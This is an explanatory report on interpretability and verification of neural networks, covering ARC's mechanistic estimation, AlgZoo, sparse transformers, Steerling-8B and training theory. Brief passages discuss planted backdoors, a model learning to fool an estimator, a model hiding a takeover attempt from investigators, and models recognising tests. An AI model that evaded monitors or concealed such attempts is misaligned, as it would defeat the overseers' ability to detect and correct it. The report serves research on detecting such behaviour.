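Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if the conditions are independent, as with the hydraulic pumps on an aircraft. A mechanistic estimate therefore needs an explanation that identifies the important dependencies. ARC expects such an explanation to be up to the size of the network and possibly just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to calculate the estimate.

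### The matching sampling principle

ARC judges its estimates against random sampling. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, then measuring its accuracy on N random inputs typically gives an error of about

√(0.953 × 0.047 / N)

or 0.2 percentage points when N is 10,000. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well with the same amount of computing. For each architecture, there should be a single estimator that works for every possible setting of the weights, provided it receives a suitable explanation no longer than the weights. In roughly the time it takes to run the network on N inputs, its average squared error should be no larger than that of sampling N times.

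As stated so far, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by requiring the estimator to do well on average over randomly chosen questions about the network. In a more practical version, another algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains. It uses about as much computing as the training itself, so it might double the total computing needed for training.

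ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but an example illustrates the idea. Suppose a network has 1,000 possible inputs and outputs 0 or 1, and nothing known about its structure favours either output. If 100 inputs are checked and all give 1, sampling would predict an average output of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 outputs and assume that half of the other 900 are 1, for an average of 0.55, because nothing it has found in the network's structure suggests that the unchecked outputs resemble the checked ones.

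Such an estimate could support the weaker kind of guarantee, which bounds the chance of failure. If the average squared error across training runs is 10⁻⁸, at most 1% of runs can have an estimate that is off by more than 0.001. That would be good enough for estimating an accuracy score, but useless for estimating a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe. The estimator also relies on the explanation without verifying it. ARC argues that this is acceptable if the algorithm that produces explanations is reliable on average, but an outsider still can't check an estimate the way they could check a compact proof.

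### AlgZoo

In January 2026, ARC published a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters to challenge anyone who hopes to understand large models completely. ARC's *AlgZoo* discusses three that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of the three has ten parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it has to find the smaller one. It is made of ReLU units without any constant terms, which means that the plane of possible inputs divides into wedges that meet at the origin. In each wedge, the network decides by calculating

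a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. It chooses x₁ as the smaller number if the result is positive and x₀ if it is negative. If a₀ and a₁ were equal, it would always be right.

ARC deduced from the weights that there are six wedges. In four of them, a₀ and a₁ differ in a direction that can't cause a mistake. In the remaining two, which lie along the line x₀ = x₁, they are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only in two thin slivers, between that line and the slightly tilted line where a₀x₀ = a₁x₁. Each sliver has an angle of about half of 1/2,048 radians, so together they occupy this fraction of a full circle:

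(2 × ½ × 1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

The inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so this is also the error rate. It is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. Finding it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. ARC also used this analysis to write down weights for a perfect version of the network, which calculates x₀ − x₁.

To decide whether an explanation is complete, ARC uses surprise accounting. A check that had a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of coming out as it did adds k bits of surprise. For this network the bill is:

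- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges
- 22 bits for two near-equalities, each accurate to 1 part in 2¹¹

Any surprise left after the explanation is added to the total, but here there is almost none. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is at most the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. Forty bits is plausibly within that limit. The limit prevents people from passing off an enormous list of cases as understanding. The number of wedges grows exponentially with depth, so checking each one in a deeper network would soon add more bits than the weights contain.

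The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC found approximate symmetries that let one calculation cover several cases, and its estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands this network.

ARC only partly understands the third network, which has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. Some of its 16 hidden units calculate the largest number with one of the inputs left out. This helps find the second-largest number, because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC built its own network on this principle, with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy. But it could explain only five units of the trained network. Most of the others have many strong connections, and the errors in ARC's approximations grew as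 it considered more complicated units. ARC couldn't produce a good estimate of the network's accuracy from what it understood, and said that an estimate that matched sampling would be a major breakthrough.

The problem was still open in August, when Christiano wrote in the discussion of his essay *Returning to ARC* (2026) that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". A commenter replied that they had solved the 432-parameter network. Their AI-written summary reported an accuracy of 0.953019 calculated from the weights, which exactly matched the figure from sampling. The code is private, so others can't check it. Such close agreement is a reason for doubt, because sampling would need about 45 billion inputs to be accurate to one part in a million. The tool may have sorted the mistakes in a sample into types instead of predicting the accuracy independently.

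### Wide random networks

ARC wants an algorithm that does this work without people inspecting individual units. It has started with untrained networks, whose weights are random. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* deals with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The task is to estimate the network's average output over random inputs without running it.

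For a single ReLU unit, this is a matter of calculus. If the unit's input follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, its average output is

σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

In a wide network, each unit in the next layer adds up hundreds of such outputs, so its input also roughly follows a bell curve and the calculation can continue. This approximation is slightly wrong at every layer, and ARC's method, cumulant propagation, corrects for the error by also tracking the most important departures from a bell curve, such as skewness.

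ARC proved that, for a fixed depth and large enough width n, its algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of about n. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did especially well on rare events. A million samples are nearly useless for estimating the probability of anything much rarer than one in a million, but with the same amount of computing, ARC's method could sometimes estimate a probability of one in a hundred million to within 30%. In practice, it often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise it for real hardware.

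The method does not yet work on trained networks. Suppose two units are each active half the time. If they are unrelated, both will be active at once about a quarter of the time. Training might instead make them always or never active together. A large network could contain very many dependencies like this, and the algorithm can't track them all, so it would need advice about which ones matter. ARC compares the problem to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case. The inductive step would be a way to update the advice after each step of training, and ARC expects this to be much harder.

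### The estimation contest

The base case is not finished either, because ARC's algorithm breaks down as networks get deeper. ARC therefore sponsored a public contest to find better ways to estimate the average outputs of random networks. The contest allowed any method, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

Phase 1 used networks 32 layers deep and 256 units wide. The organisers reported in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". These were much better than plain random sampling. Contestants spread their inputs very evenly and skipped units that almost never became active, so they used some knowledge of the networks' structure.

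*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the published methods, shows how far cumulant methods were behind sampling. One team improved on ARC's approach enough to cut the squared error in the last layer by 77%, but its error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread sampling. The same team used a mechanistic calculation for the early layers to correct a sampled estimate of the final output, which reduced the error by about 18%. Combining mechanistic calculation with sampling may therefore be more useful than using either alone.

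For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October, the organisers made the networks half as deep and four times as wide to give cumulant methods a better chance. This seems to have helped. While the phase was still open, the one-person team 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that it ranked about tenth with a cumulant method.

Phase 1 is evidence against ARC's current algorithm for deep networks, but weaker evidence against the whole plan, because random networks have very little structure to exploit. ARC hopes only to match sampling on them, and to do much better on trained networks, where a good explanation would have more structure to use. It has not yet shown that advantage on any trained network larger than the ones it has analysed by hand.

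### Christiano's bet

Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, argues in his essay that neural networks differ from other computations in degree, not in kind. Computer experiments often surprise the people who run them. Simulated billiard balls may collect on one side of the table, or a search program may succeed 99% of the time when its author expected 1%. In essentially every case, he writes, people have eventually understood the result well enough to predict it. Language models are the exception. People can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but nobody can calculate the rate from its weights. He thinks this is because the model is far more complex than anything people have explained before.

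Christiano considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. ARC also needs explanations to be not much harder to find than the phenomena, and he gives this less than even odds. Mathematicians have found and explained phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated phenomena, and ARC hopes gradient descent can find their explanations too.

The history of mathematics may be a biased guide, because people tend to study things that are simple enough to explain. AlgZoo also provides contrary evidence so far. Training a network with 432 parameters takes very little computing, but researchers haven't managed to explain it despite substantial effort. But they worked largely by hand, so this doesn't test whether an automated search for explanations would succeed.

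Christiano thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks the work is worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before then. He estimates that ARC's work could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

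### Objections to ARC's plan

One commenter called the plan a bet on P = NP. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail but that it isn't really related to P = NP. ARC wants to build the explanation during training, while the network's structure is forming, so that it doesn't have to search the finished weights for one. This wouldn't help someone who receives only the weights from a dishonest trainer, who could have planted an undetectable backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues described.

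A harder problem is that some of a model's behaviour can't be explained from the model alone. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because of a fact about the world, which the explanation has to take as given. But an explanation that also took as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to would be useless for safety. Christiano proposes learning facts about the data separately, then explaining how the network's computations use them. ARC has concentrated on cases where the inputs have an exact mathematical description, so it hasn't yet shown that this separation works.

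Another commenter asked why a model that learns to pass behavioural tests wouldn't also learn to fool the estimator. Christiano replied that a mechanistic estimate, unlike a behavioural test, would depend on how the model reaches its decisions, including what it would do in other situations. This is an advantage as long as the estimate stays accurate when the model is trained to lower it.

The broadest objection came from a commenter, who argued that alignment can't be determined from a model's computations alone, because following an instruction literally can be helpful or negligent depending on what the user wanted and on facts the model may not have. Christiano agrees that the estimator would never report that a model "is trying to take over". Instead, someone could ask it how likely an investigation of a particular incident would be to find something horribly wrong. That probability should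 rise sharply when a takeover attempt begins, unless the model could hide the attempt from the investigators. Christiano has ideas for asking about the hidden causes of what people observe, but describes them as "far from a complete story".

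## Can networks be built to be understandable from the start?

Researchers can build networks that are much easier to understand than ordinary ones, but the most readable are small or very inefficient. Some language models are marketed as interpretable by construction, meaning that their architecture or training forces their workings into a form people can follow. The largest of these is readable mainly in its last step.

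### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In the 2010s, many researchers responded to opaque models by building separate tools to explain them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that courts and hospitals should instead use models people can understand. She reasoned that an explanation that always agreed with the opaque model could replace it, while one that sometimes disagreed would mislead people in those cases.

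One of Rudin's examples is a set of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. Otherwise they predict no arrest. On records from Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use and whose formula is secret.

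Simple models often do about as well as complex ones on tables of this kind, such as medical records and loan applications. The outcomes are noisy, so many models fit them almost equally well, including some simple ones. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) accepted black boxes for low-stakes jobs such as online advertising, but questioned whether high-stakes decisions ever require them. It also said that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable alternative.

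### Additive models

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Training finds the constant b and the shapes of the curves, which anyone can plot. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues used a model of this kind, with some extra terms for pairs of inputs, to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It was about as accurate as the opaque models they tried. It also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more intensively. A doctor who saw this could delete the asthma term before anyone used the model to decide who should be sent home. An opaque network could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

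Additive models are also easy to verify. In a purely additive model, each input affects only one curve, which avoids the shared dependence that made interval bounds too loose for the two-unit ReLU network. If income contributes between 0 and 4 points and debt between −3 and 0, and the two can vary independently, the exact limits on the total are b − 3 and b + 4.

Developers can go further and allow only income curves that never fall. The mortgage regulator from the earlier example would then have a guarantee that a higher income alone never lowers an applicant's score, whatever weights training produces.

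The curves can still mislead. If a table records height in both centimetres and inches, training can divide the effect of height between two curves in any proportion. One curve might even slope the wrong way while the other compensates, so neither would show the true effect of height even though their total would be correct.

Language is much harder because text has no ready-made column for sarcasm or deception, as a loan table has for income. Suppose an additive model scores a phrase by adding +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and some number n for "not". "Not good" should score below zero, which requires n to be less than −1, but "not bad" should score above zero, which requires n to be more than 1. Terms for pairs of words would fix this example, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and meaning often depends on far more than two words. Rudin's evidence from tables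 therefore doesn't show that a readable model could match a large language model.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

When raw inputs have no clear meaning, a network can learn to extract features that do. In a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, a network first scores a list of named concepts. A second, usually much simpler function then makes the prediction from those scores alone.

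For example, a bird classifier might give a photograph 0.9 for "yellow breast" and 0.1 for "hooked beak". If the weights for "goldfinch" are 3 and −2, the goldfinch score is

3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 2.5

A birdwatcher who disagrees about the beak can change the beak's score to 1 and see the total fall to 0.7. Developers need training examples labeled with both the concepts and the final answer. The network that scores the concepts can be as opaque as any other.

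The concepts may also carry information that their names don't mention, which is called concept leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Suppose the network gives articles about women's sport a sports score of 0.90 and articles about men's sport a score of 0.92. A person reading the scores would take both to mean "sports". If the next function multiplies the score by 100, the hidden difference changes the result by two points.

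Training encourages leakage when the list of concepts omits something useful for the prediction. Koh and colleagues proposed training the two halves separately and giving the second half the true concept labels, so that training no longer rewards the first half for encoding extra information. But if the named concepts are insufficient, blocking the leak makes the model less accurate. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the small differences, though a network could still pass on extra information by marking a concept as present when it isn't.

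### Simpler functions inside the network

Other designs don't need a list of concepts. They change the network's arithmetic so that each part is easier to read.

An ordinary network puts a number on each connection and applies a fixed function, such as ReLU, at each unit. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network, which Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts a learned curve on each connection, and its units only add. The name refers to a theorem from the 1950s. It states that any continuous function of several variables, over a bounded region, can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. Multiplication is an example:

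xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

The network adds and subtracts x and y, applies one curve to each result, and then adds the outputs. Anyone who plotted the curves would see two parabolas and could recover the formula.

This works well for rediscovering short scientific formulas. It is less promising for language, because a layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million curves, and each later curve acts on a sum of earlier ones. Liu and colleagues reported that training was usually about ten times slower than for an ordinary network with the same number of parameters.

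Bilinear layers drop the fixed function altogether. Each unit calculates two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together. A unit might compute

(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂²

The right-hand side shows that x₁ raises the output and x₂ lowers it, whatever their signs. If x₁² + x₂² is at most 1, the output ranges from −1 to 1. Standard linear algebra can break any such unit into squares like this, however many inputs it has. In 2024 Michael Pearce, Thomas Dooms and colleagues used this to find parts of small image and language models from their weights, without running the models on data. Bilinear layers, which are closely related to the SwiGLU layers common in language models, also perform competitively.

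The algebra becomes less helpful with more layers. Two bilinear layers in a row produce terms that each multiply four inputs together, and ten layers produce terms that multiply 1,024. With 1,000 inputs, each output of the second layer can already have about 42 billion terms.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) treat this as a general problem. If researchers divide a model into the wrong parts, they can describe every part perfectly and still not understand the whole. The paper proposes that each part's description should be detailed enough to rebuild what the part does, within some tolerance, so that people can combine the descriptions to recover the model's behaviour. For example, "a mathematical function" is a true description of any part, but nobody could rebuild the part from it. Small errors within the tolerance can still grow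 as they pass through later layers, as they did in proofs based on crosscoders.

### OpenAI's sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept the transformer architecture but forced most of its weights to zero. A neuron with few connections has few ways to mix unrelated concepts, and people have fewer connections to trace.

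They trained the models on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring the sign, and set the rest to zero. If a matrix held 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and could keep only half its weights, 0.2 and 0.1 would become zero. They began with every weight allowed to be non-zero and usually tightened the limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be non-zero at each point.

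To measure how readable the models were, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could do it. They froze all the other components at their average activations and required the circuit to give the right answer a probability of about 86%. When a sparse model and an ordinary (dense) model performed equally well on Python code overall, the sparse model's circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many connections. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the model couldn't easily take over.

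The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

A second circuit decides whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers predicted that this method would fail on long lists. One opening bracket in 10 tokens (words or symbols) gives an average of 0.1, while two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the circuit can mistake a long nested list for a flat one. When they tested the whole model, it made this mistake, and so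 did dense models of similar ability.

That prediction is strong evidence for the explanation because it identified a failure outside the examples used to find the circuit. The failure also shows why a readable model isn't necessarily reliable. Training had produced a shortcut that worked on most code, whereas a programmer would have matched brackets by counting them.

A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, was only partly readable. The researchers had chosen all three because they seemed simple. In a comment on Gao's 2025 forum post of the same title, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

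### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Chips are designed to multiply full matrices, so they run little faster when most entries are scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to help, but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

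OpenAI found that, for a fixed number of non-zero weights, a larger model was both more capable and easier to read, because there were more places to put its connections. But the team could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists this as unsolved. Other researchers now work near that limit. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports training models with about 416 million weights to suggest steps in formal proofs, and the sparsest had about 42 million non-zero weights.

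Gao and colleagues suggest two ways around the cost. One is to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for the same circuits in more capable dense models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. The sparse model would cover only an important subject, such as deception. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and sent the change across a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test with the end of a line of code had a weaker effect.

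Limiting how many neurons are active, instead of how many connections they have, may have smaller drawbacks. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small models on children's stories and let only a fixed number of neurons in each layer be active at a time (8 of 8,192 in their main model). A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to predict whether the neuron would be active in new passages. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for random guessing.

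They trained 35 models to see what this costs, and found that the loss was roughly

1.70 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M measures the width of the layers. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss, but making the layers about 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. That is a far smaller penalty than for sparse weights. The models had only five layers, however, and their attention was not sparse.

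Korznikov and colleagues knew which neurons the model was using, so they could also test the sparse dictionaries that researchers apply to ordinary models. They compared each neuron's true output direction with the closest one in a dictionary, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.465 for a standard dictionary and 0.709 for one that also learned from the layer's inputs. They had given both dictionaries the correct number of neurons and the correct number of active ones, numbers that nobody knows for an ordinary model.

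### Do small circuits describe the model?

Jacob Drori, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, repeated OpenAI's experiment using models trained on simple stories. Drori's *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. It also reported that the extraction method can find circuits the model doesn't use.

Drori showed this with a nonsense task. The model read phrases such as "when Leo ran," and had to continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It had no reason to learn this rule, but the extraction method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. If a search can switch off any of thousands of components, it may find a combination that produces almost any simple behaviour.

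Another test used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the right next word is "her". Every example used to extract the circuits had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite sex to the second. Drori then tried sentences with two men or two women. The full model gave the right word an average probability of 81%, but many of the extracted circuits gave it a probability near zero. Those circuits were readable and accurate on the original examples, but anyone using them to predict the model's behaviour on the new sentences would have been wrong.

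Drori blames the extraction method, not sparse training itself. Drori froze unused components at zero, which gives smaller but possibly less faithful circuits than freezing them at their averages, as OpenAI did. Using averages gave circuits of around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". A commenter suggested switching off random or deliberately awkward subsets of the unused components, so that a circuit would pass only if it worked whatever the others were doing. This test would be closer to what a proof requires than freezing every unused component at a fixed value.

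Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short program to predict where in a text the weight would matter. Then they restored the weight only in those places. The prediction counted as good if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and if restoring the weight everywhere else instead recovered no more than 25%. The prediction also had to work on new text.

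By this standard they could explain 15% of the non-zero weights they sampled from one of OpenAI's sparse models and about 10% from one of Drori's. The figures for two dense models were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training clearly helps, and the success rate rose to about a quarter for the weights that mattered most. But most of the non-zero weights remain unexplained even in these small models, and the standard only requires knowing when a weight matters, not what it does.

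### Steerling-8B

The startup Guide Labs has built a concept bottleneck into a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its launch post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), advertises "the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates" to the prompt, to concepts and to training data. The company used software to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,000 concepts, such as state elections and Mediterranean cuisine. The model also learns roughly 100,000 unlabelled concepts.

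Just before Steerling chooses a word, it rebuilds its internal state as a sum of three parts. The last operation is linear, so the score for each possible word is also a sum:

score = labelled concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

This breakdown is exact, unlike the approximate ones that a sparse dictionary gives for an ordinary model. But everything before that point is a large transformer with ordinary learned weights. The sum can show that "state elections" raised the score of the word "ballot", but not how the model identified the passage's topic as state elections. Madsen and colleagues, who built the model, say they do not claim that people can understand all of it.

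The developers calculate that concepts account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to a word's score. This figure includes the discovered concepts, which they train to reproduce whatever the labelled ones miss. People can't read the discovered concepts until someone works out what they mean, so the readable share may be much smaller.

The labels are reasonable on average, but nobody has checked them all. Nine people looked at lists of words associated with 100 of the labelled concepts. In 55% of their responses they recognised a clear concept, and in 17% they judged the list to be mostly noise. In a blind comparison of labels for 34 concepts, people rated the software's labels 3.98 out of 5 and human ones 3.50. Those ratings are for the labels on the training text. For the finished model, an AI judge rated how well the words that each concept promotes match its label, and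 the average was 3.77 out of 5.

The forum post *Steerling-8B* objected that training a model to look interpretable could produce labels that have no effect on its decisions. The design answers part of this objection, because the concepts are terms in the sum that determines the output, so changing one must change the output scores. The labels could still be wrong or incomplete, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that concepts can leak. To discourage this, they often replaced the model's own concept scores with the true labels during training. They also penalised overlap between labelled and discovered concepts, but the overlap rose sharply in the last third of the main training run.

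Controlling the model through its concepts was also difficult. Near the end of that run, the team tried to make it write about 72 randomly chosen concepts by strengthening each one internally. This brought out the concept slightly better than asking for it in the prompt, scoring 1.07 out of 2 compared with 0.91. But the writing was worse, scoring 0.97 for quality compared with 1.59 for prompting. Some of the less common concepts never became active, however much the team strengthened them. The model had never encountered this kind of internal change in training, so the developers added it to a later training phase.

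### What interpretability costs Steerling

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the technical report, compares Steerling with six open models of similar size. These are some of the results, as percentages:

| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
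| Steerling-8B | 1 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |

The other six average 57.8, so Steerling is about 6 points behind. Guide Labs says Steerling is ahead of models trained on comparable budgets. That is true of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA used about as much computing as those two and scored 10 points more than Steerling. All these models are far weaker than the best ones available in 2026.

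The table doesn't show how much interpretability alone affects performance, because the models had different training data. For a fairer test, Guide Labs trained pairs of smaller models with and without the concept module. The models with the module performed slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with the amount of computing. Guide Labs concludes that interpretability reduces performance by a small, fixed amount. It used the small models with the module to forecast a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. This supports the forecasting method fairly well, but it doesn't show how an 8-billion-parameter model without the module would have performed.

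The loss in capability also depends on how much of the model has to be readable. The developers could have removed the remainder from the sum so that every score depended entirely on concepts, but they kept it because removing it reduced capability too much in small-scale tests. According to the launch post, removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the loss may be modest for some uses.

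A bank that has to justify its loan decisions might accept a slightly weaker model, but a company competing to build the most capable system probably wouldn't, and it certainly wouldn't accept one that costs 100 times as much to run. OpenAI's researchers don't propose selling sparse models for general use. Guide Labs is betting that the performance gap will stay small enough for customers to ignore.

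### Networks that are easier to check

Gradient descent still sets the weights in all these designs, but the designer restricts the values they can take. How much this adds to a guarantee depends on the restriction. If the designer forces an income curve to rise, we know before training starts that the finished model will have that property. Forcing most weights to zero doesn't prove anything about behaviour by itself, but it could make a later proof much easier.

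In the earlier example, the proof failed because 100 unexplained parts could each shift the score by 0.1 points, or 10 in total, and the right answer led by only 5. The main components of OpenAI's quotation-mark circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. If each of the other 32 could shift the score by at most 0.1 points, the total would be at most 3.2 and the proof would succeed. In the bracket circuit, a few channels alone have 283 connections, so the same calculation would allow a shift of nearly 28 points. Gao and colleagues tested their circuits on examples and did not prove bounds like these.

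A concept bottleneck could help with specifications by giving developers named quantities to use in them. Suppose a bank uses a model like Steerling and requires that an applicant's religion never affect a decision. The bank can set the "religion" concept to zero and prove that this term adds nothing to any score. But information about religion could still reach the output through a discovered concept, the remainder, or another labelled concept that leaks it, such as "community activities". Proving that the requirement holds would mean ruling out all of those paths.

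## Could a theory of training predict what training will produce?

Metallurgists can predict the strength of steel from its ingredients and how a mill heats, rolls and cools it, without tracking individual atoms. With a similar theory of training, developers could base a guarantee on how they trained a network, instead of analysing the internals of each finished network. Current theory can forecast some averages well, such as how accurately a model will predict text, but it can't yet predict which goals or rare behaviours training will produce.

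### The comparison with steel

Steel consists of small crystals called grains, and smaller grains make it stronger. Part of its strength is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the average grain width, so making the grains a quarter as wide doubles that part. Nobody needs to know where any particular grain is, because a beam contains a vast number of them and its strength depends mainly on the average.

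In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make a similar comparison with industrial chemistry. Chemical engineers control ingredients and conditions to get the product they want. AI developers likewise control the data, architecture and optimiser to reach a target loss, but they don't know in advance exactly what the resulting model will be able to do.

A steelmaker can also cut a sample from a batch and pull it until it breaks. The result is good evidence about the rest of the batch because the same process gives nearly the same steel. A developer who trains a larger model is making something new, and a language model, unlike steel, can recognise a test. Even for steel, averages aren't always enough, because cracks tend to start at the worst flaw. In the 1940s, some American Liberty ships broke in two, partly because their steel turned brittle in cold water,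 which ordinary strength tests in a warm laboratory would not have revealed.

### Step sizes and very wide networks

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers are starting to develop a "mechanics" of training, comparable to mechanics in physics. They admit that theory still plays little part in everyday practice, but it already makes some accurate predictions.

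One of these concerns the step size. In the earlier one-weight network, the loss is (w − 2)², which has a curvature of 2. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the right answer by

1 − 2 × step size

With the earlier step size of 0.1, this is 0.8, so w approaches 2 steadily. With a step size above 1, it is below −1, so w overshoots by more each time. In general, training becomes unstable in any direction where the curvature is more than 2 divided by the step size. When researchers train a typical network on its whole dataset at every step, the greatest curvature rises to about this limit and stays there. Developers can therefore roughly predict the trained network's greatest curvature from the step size they choose.

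Theorists can predict much more about extremely wide networks. Suppose a network adds up contributions from 10,000 units and divides the total by √10,000, or 100. If training shifts every contribution by just 0.01 in the helpful direction, the output changes by

10,000 × 0.01 / 100 = 1

Each unit barely changes, so the output is almost a linear function of the weights. Theorists can then calculate where training will end, as they can for the one-weight network, and the average error on new data. The calculation becomes exact as the width goes to infinity.

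Units that barely change can't learn new features, and this theory often overestimates how much data real networks need. If the network divides the total by 10,000 instead of 100, each contribution has to shift by 1 to change the output by 1, so the units do learn features. Simon and colleagues compare the first case to a material that springs back after bending, and the second to one bent so far that its internal structure changes. Researchers have solved the second case only for some simplified networks and data.

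This work has already helped developers choose settings. Normally the best step size falls as a network gets wider, so a value tuned on a small model is too high for a wider one. A method called μP rescales the settings so that the best step size stays nearly constant. Developers can then tune the step size on a small model, using less compute, and keep the same value for a large one. The theory strictly applies only to networks of infinite width, and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes.

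### Scaling laws and average loss

Developers can also forecast how well a large model will predict text before they train it. They use a scaling law, a formula such as

loss = a × C^(−b)

where C is the amount of computing. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and the number of weights. Developers find a and b by training small models, because no theory can reliably predict b in realistic settings.

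*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes laws that predict the loss on each kind of text from the mixture of training data. In a simplified version, the loss on computer code might be 1 + e^(−5r), where r is the share of code in the data. Raising that share from 10% to 30% would reduce the loss from about 1.61 to 1.22.

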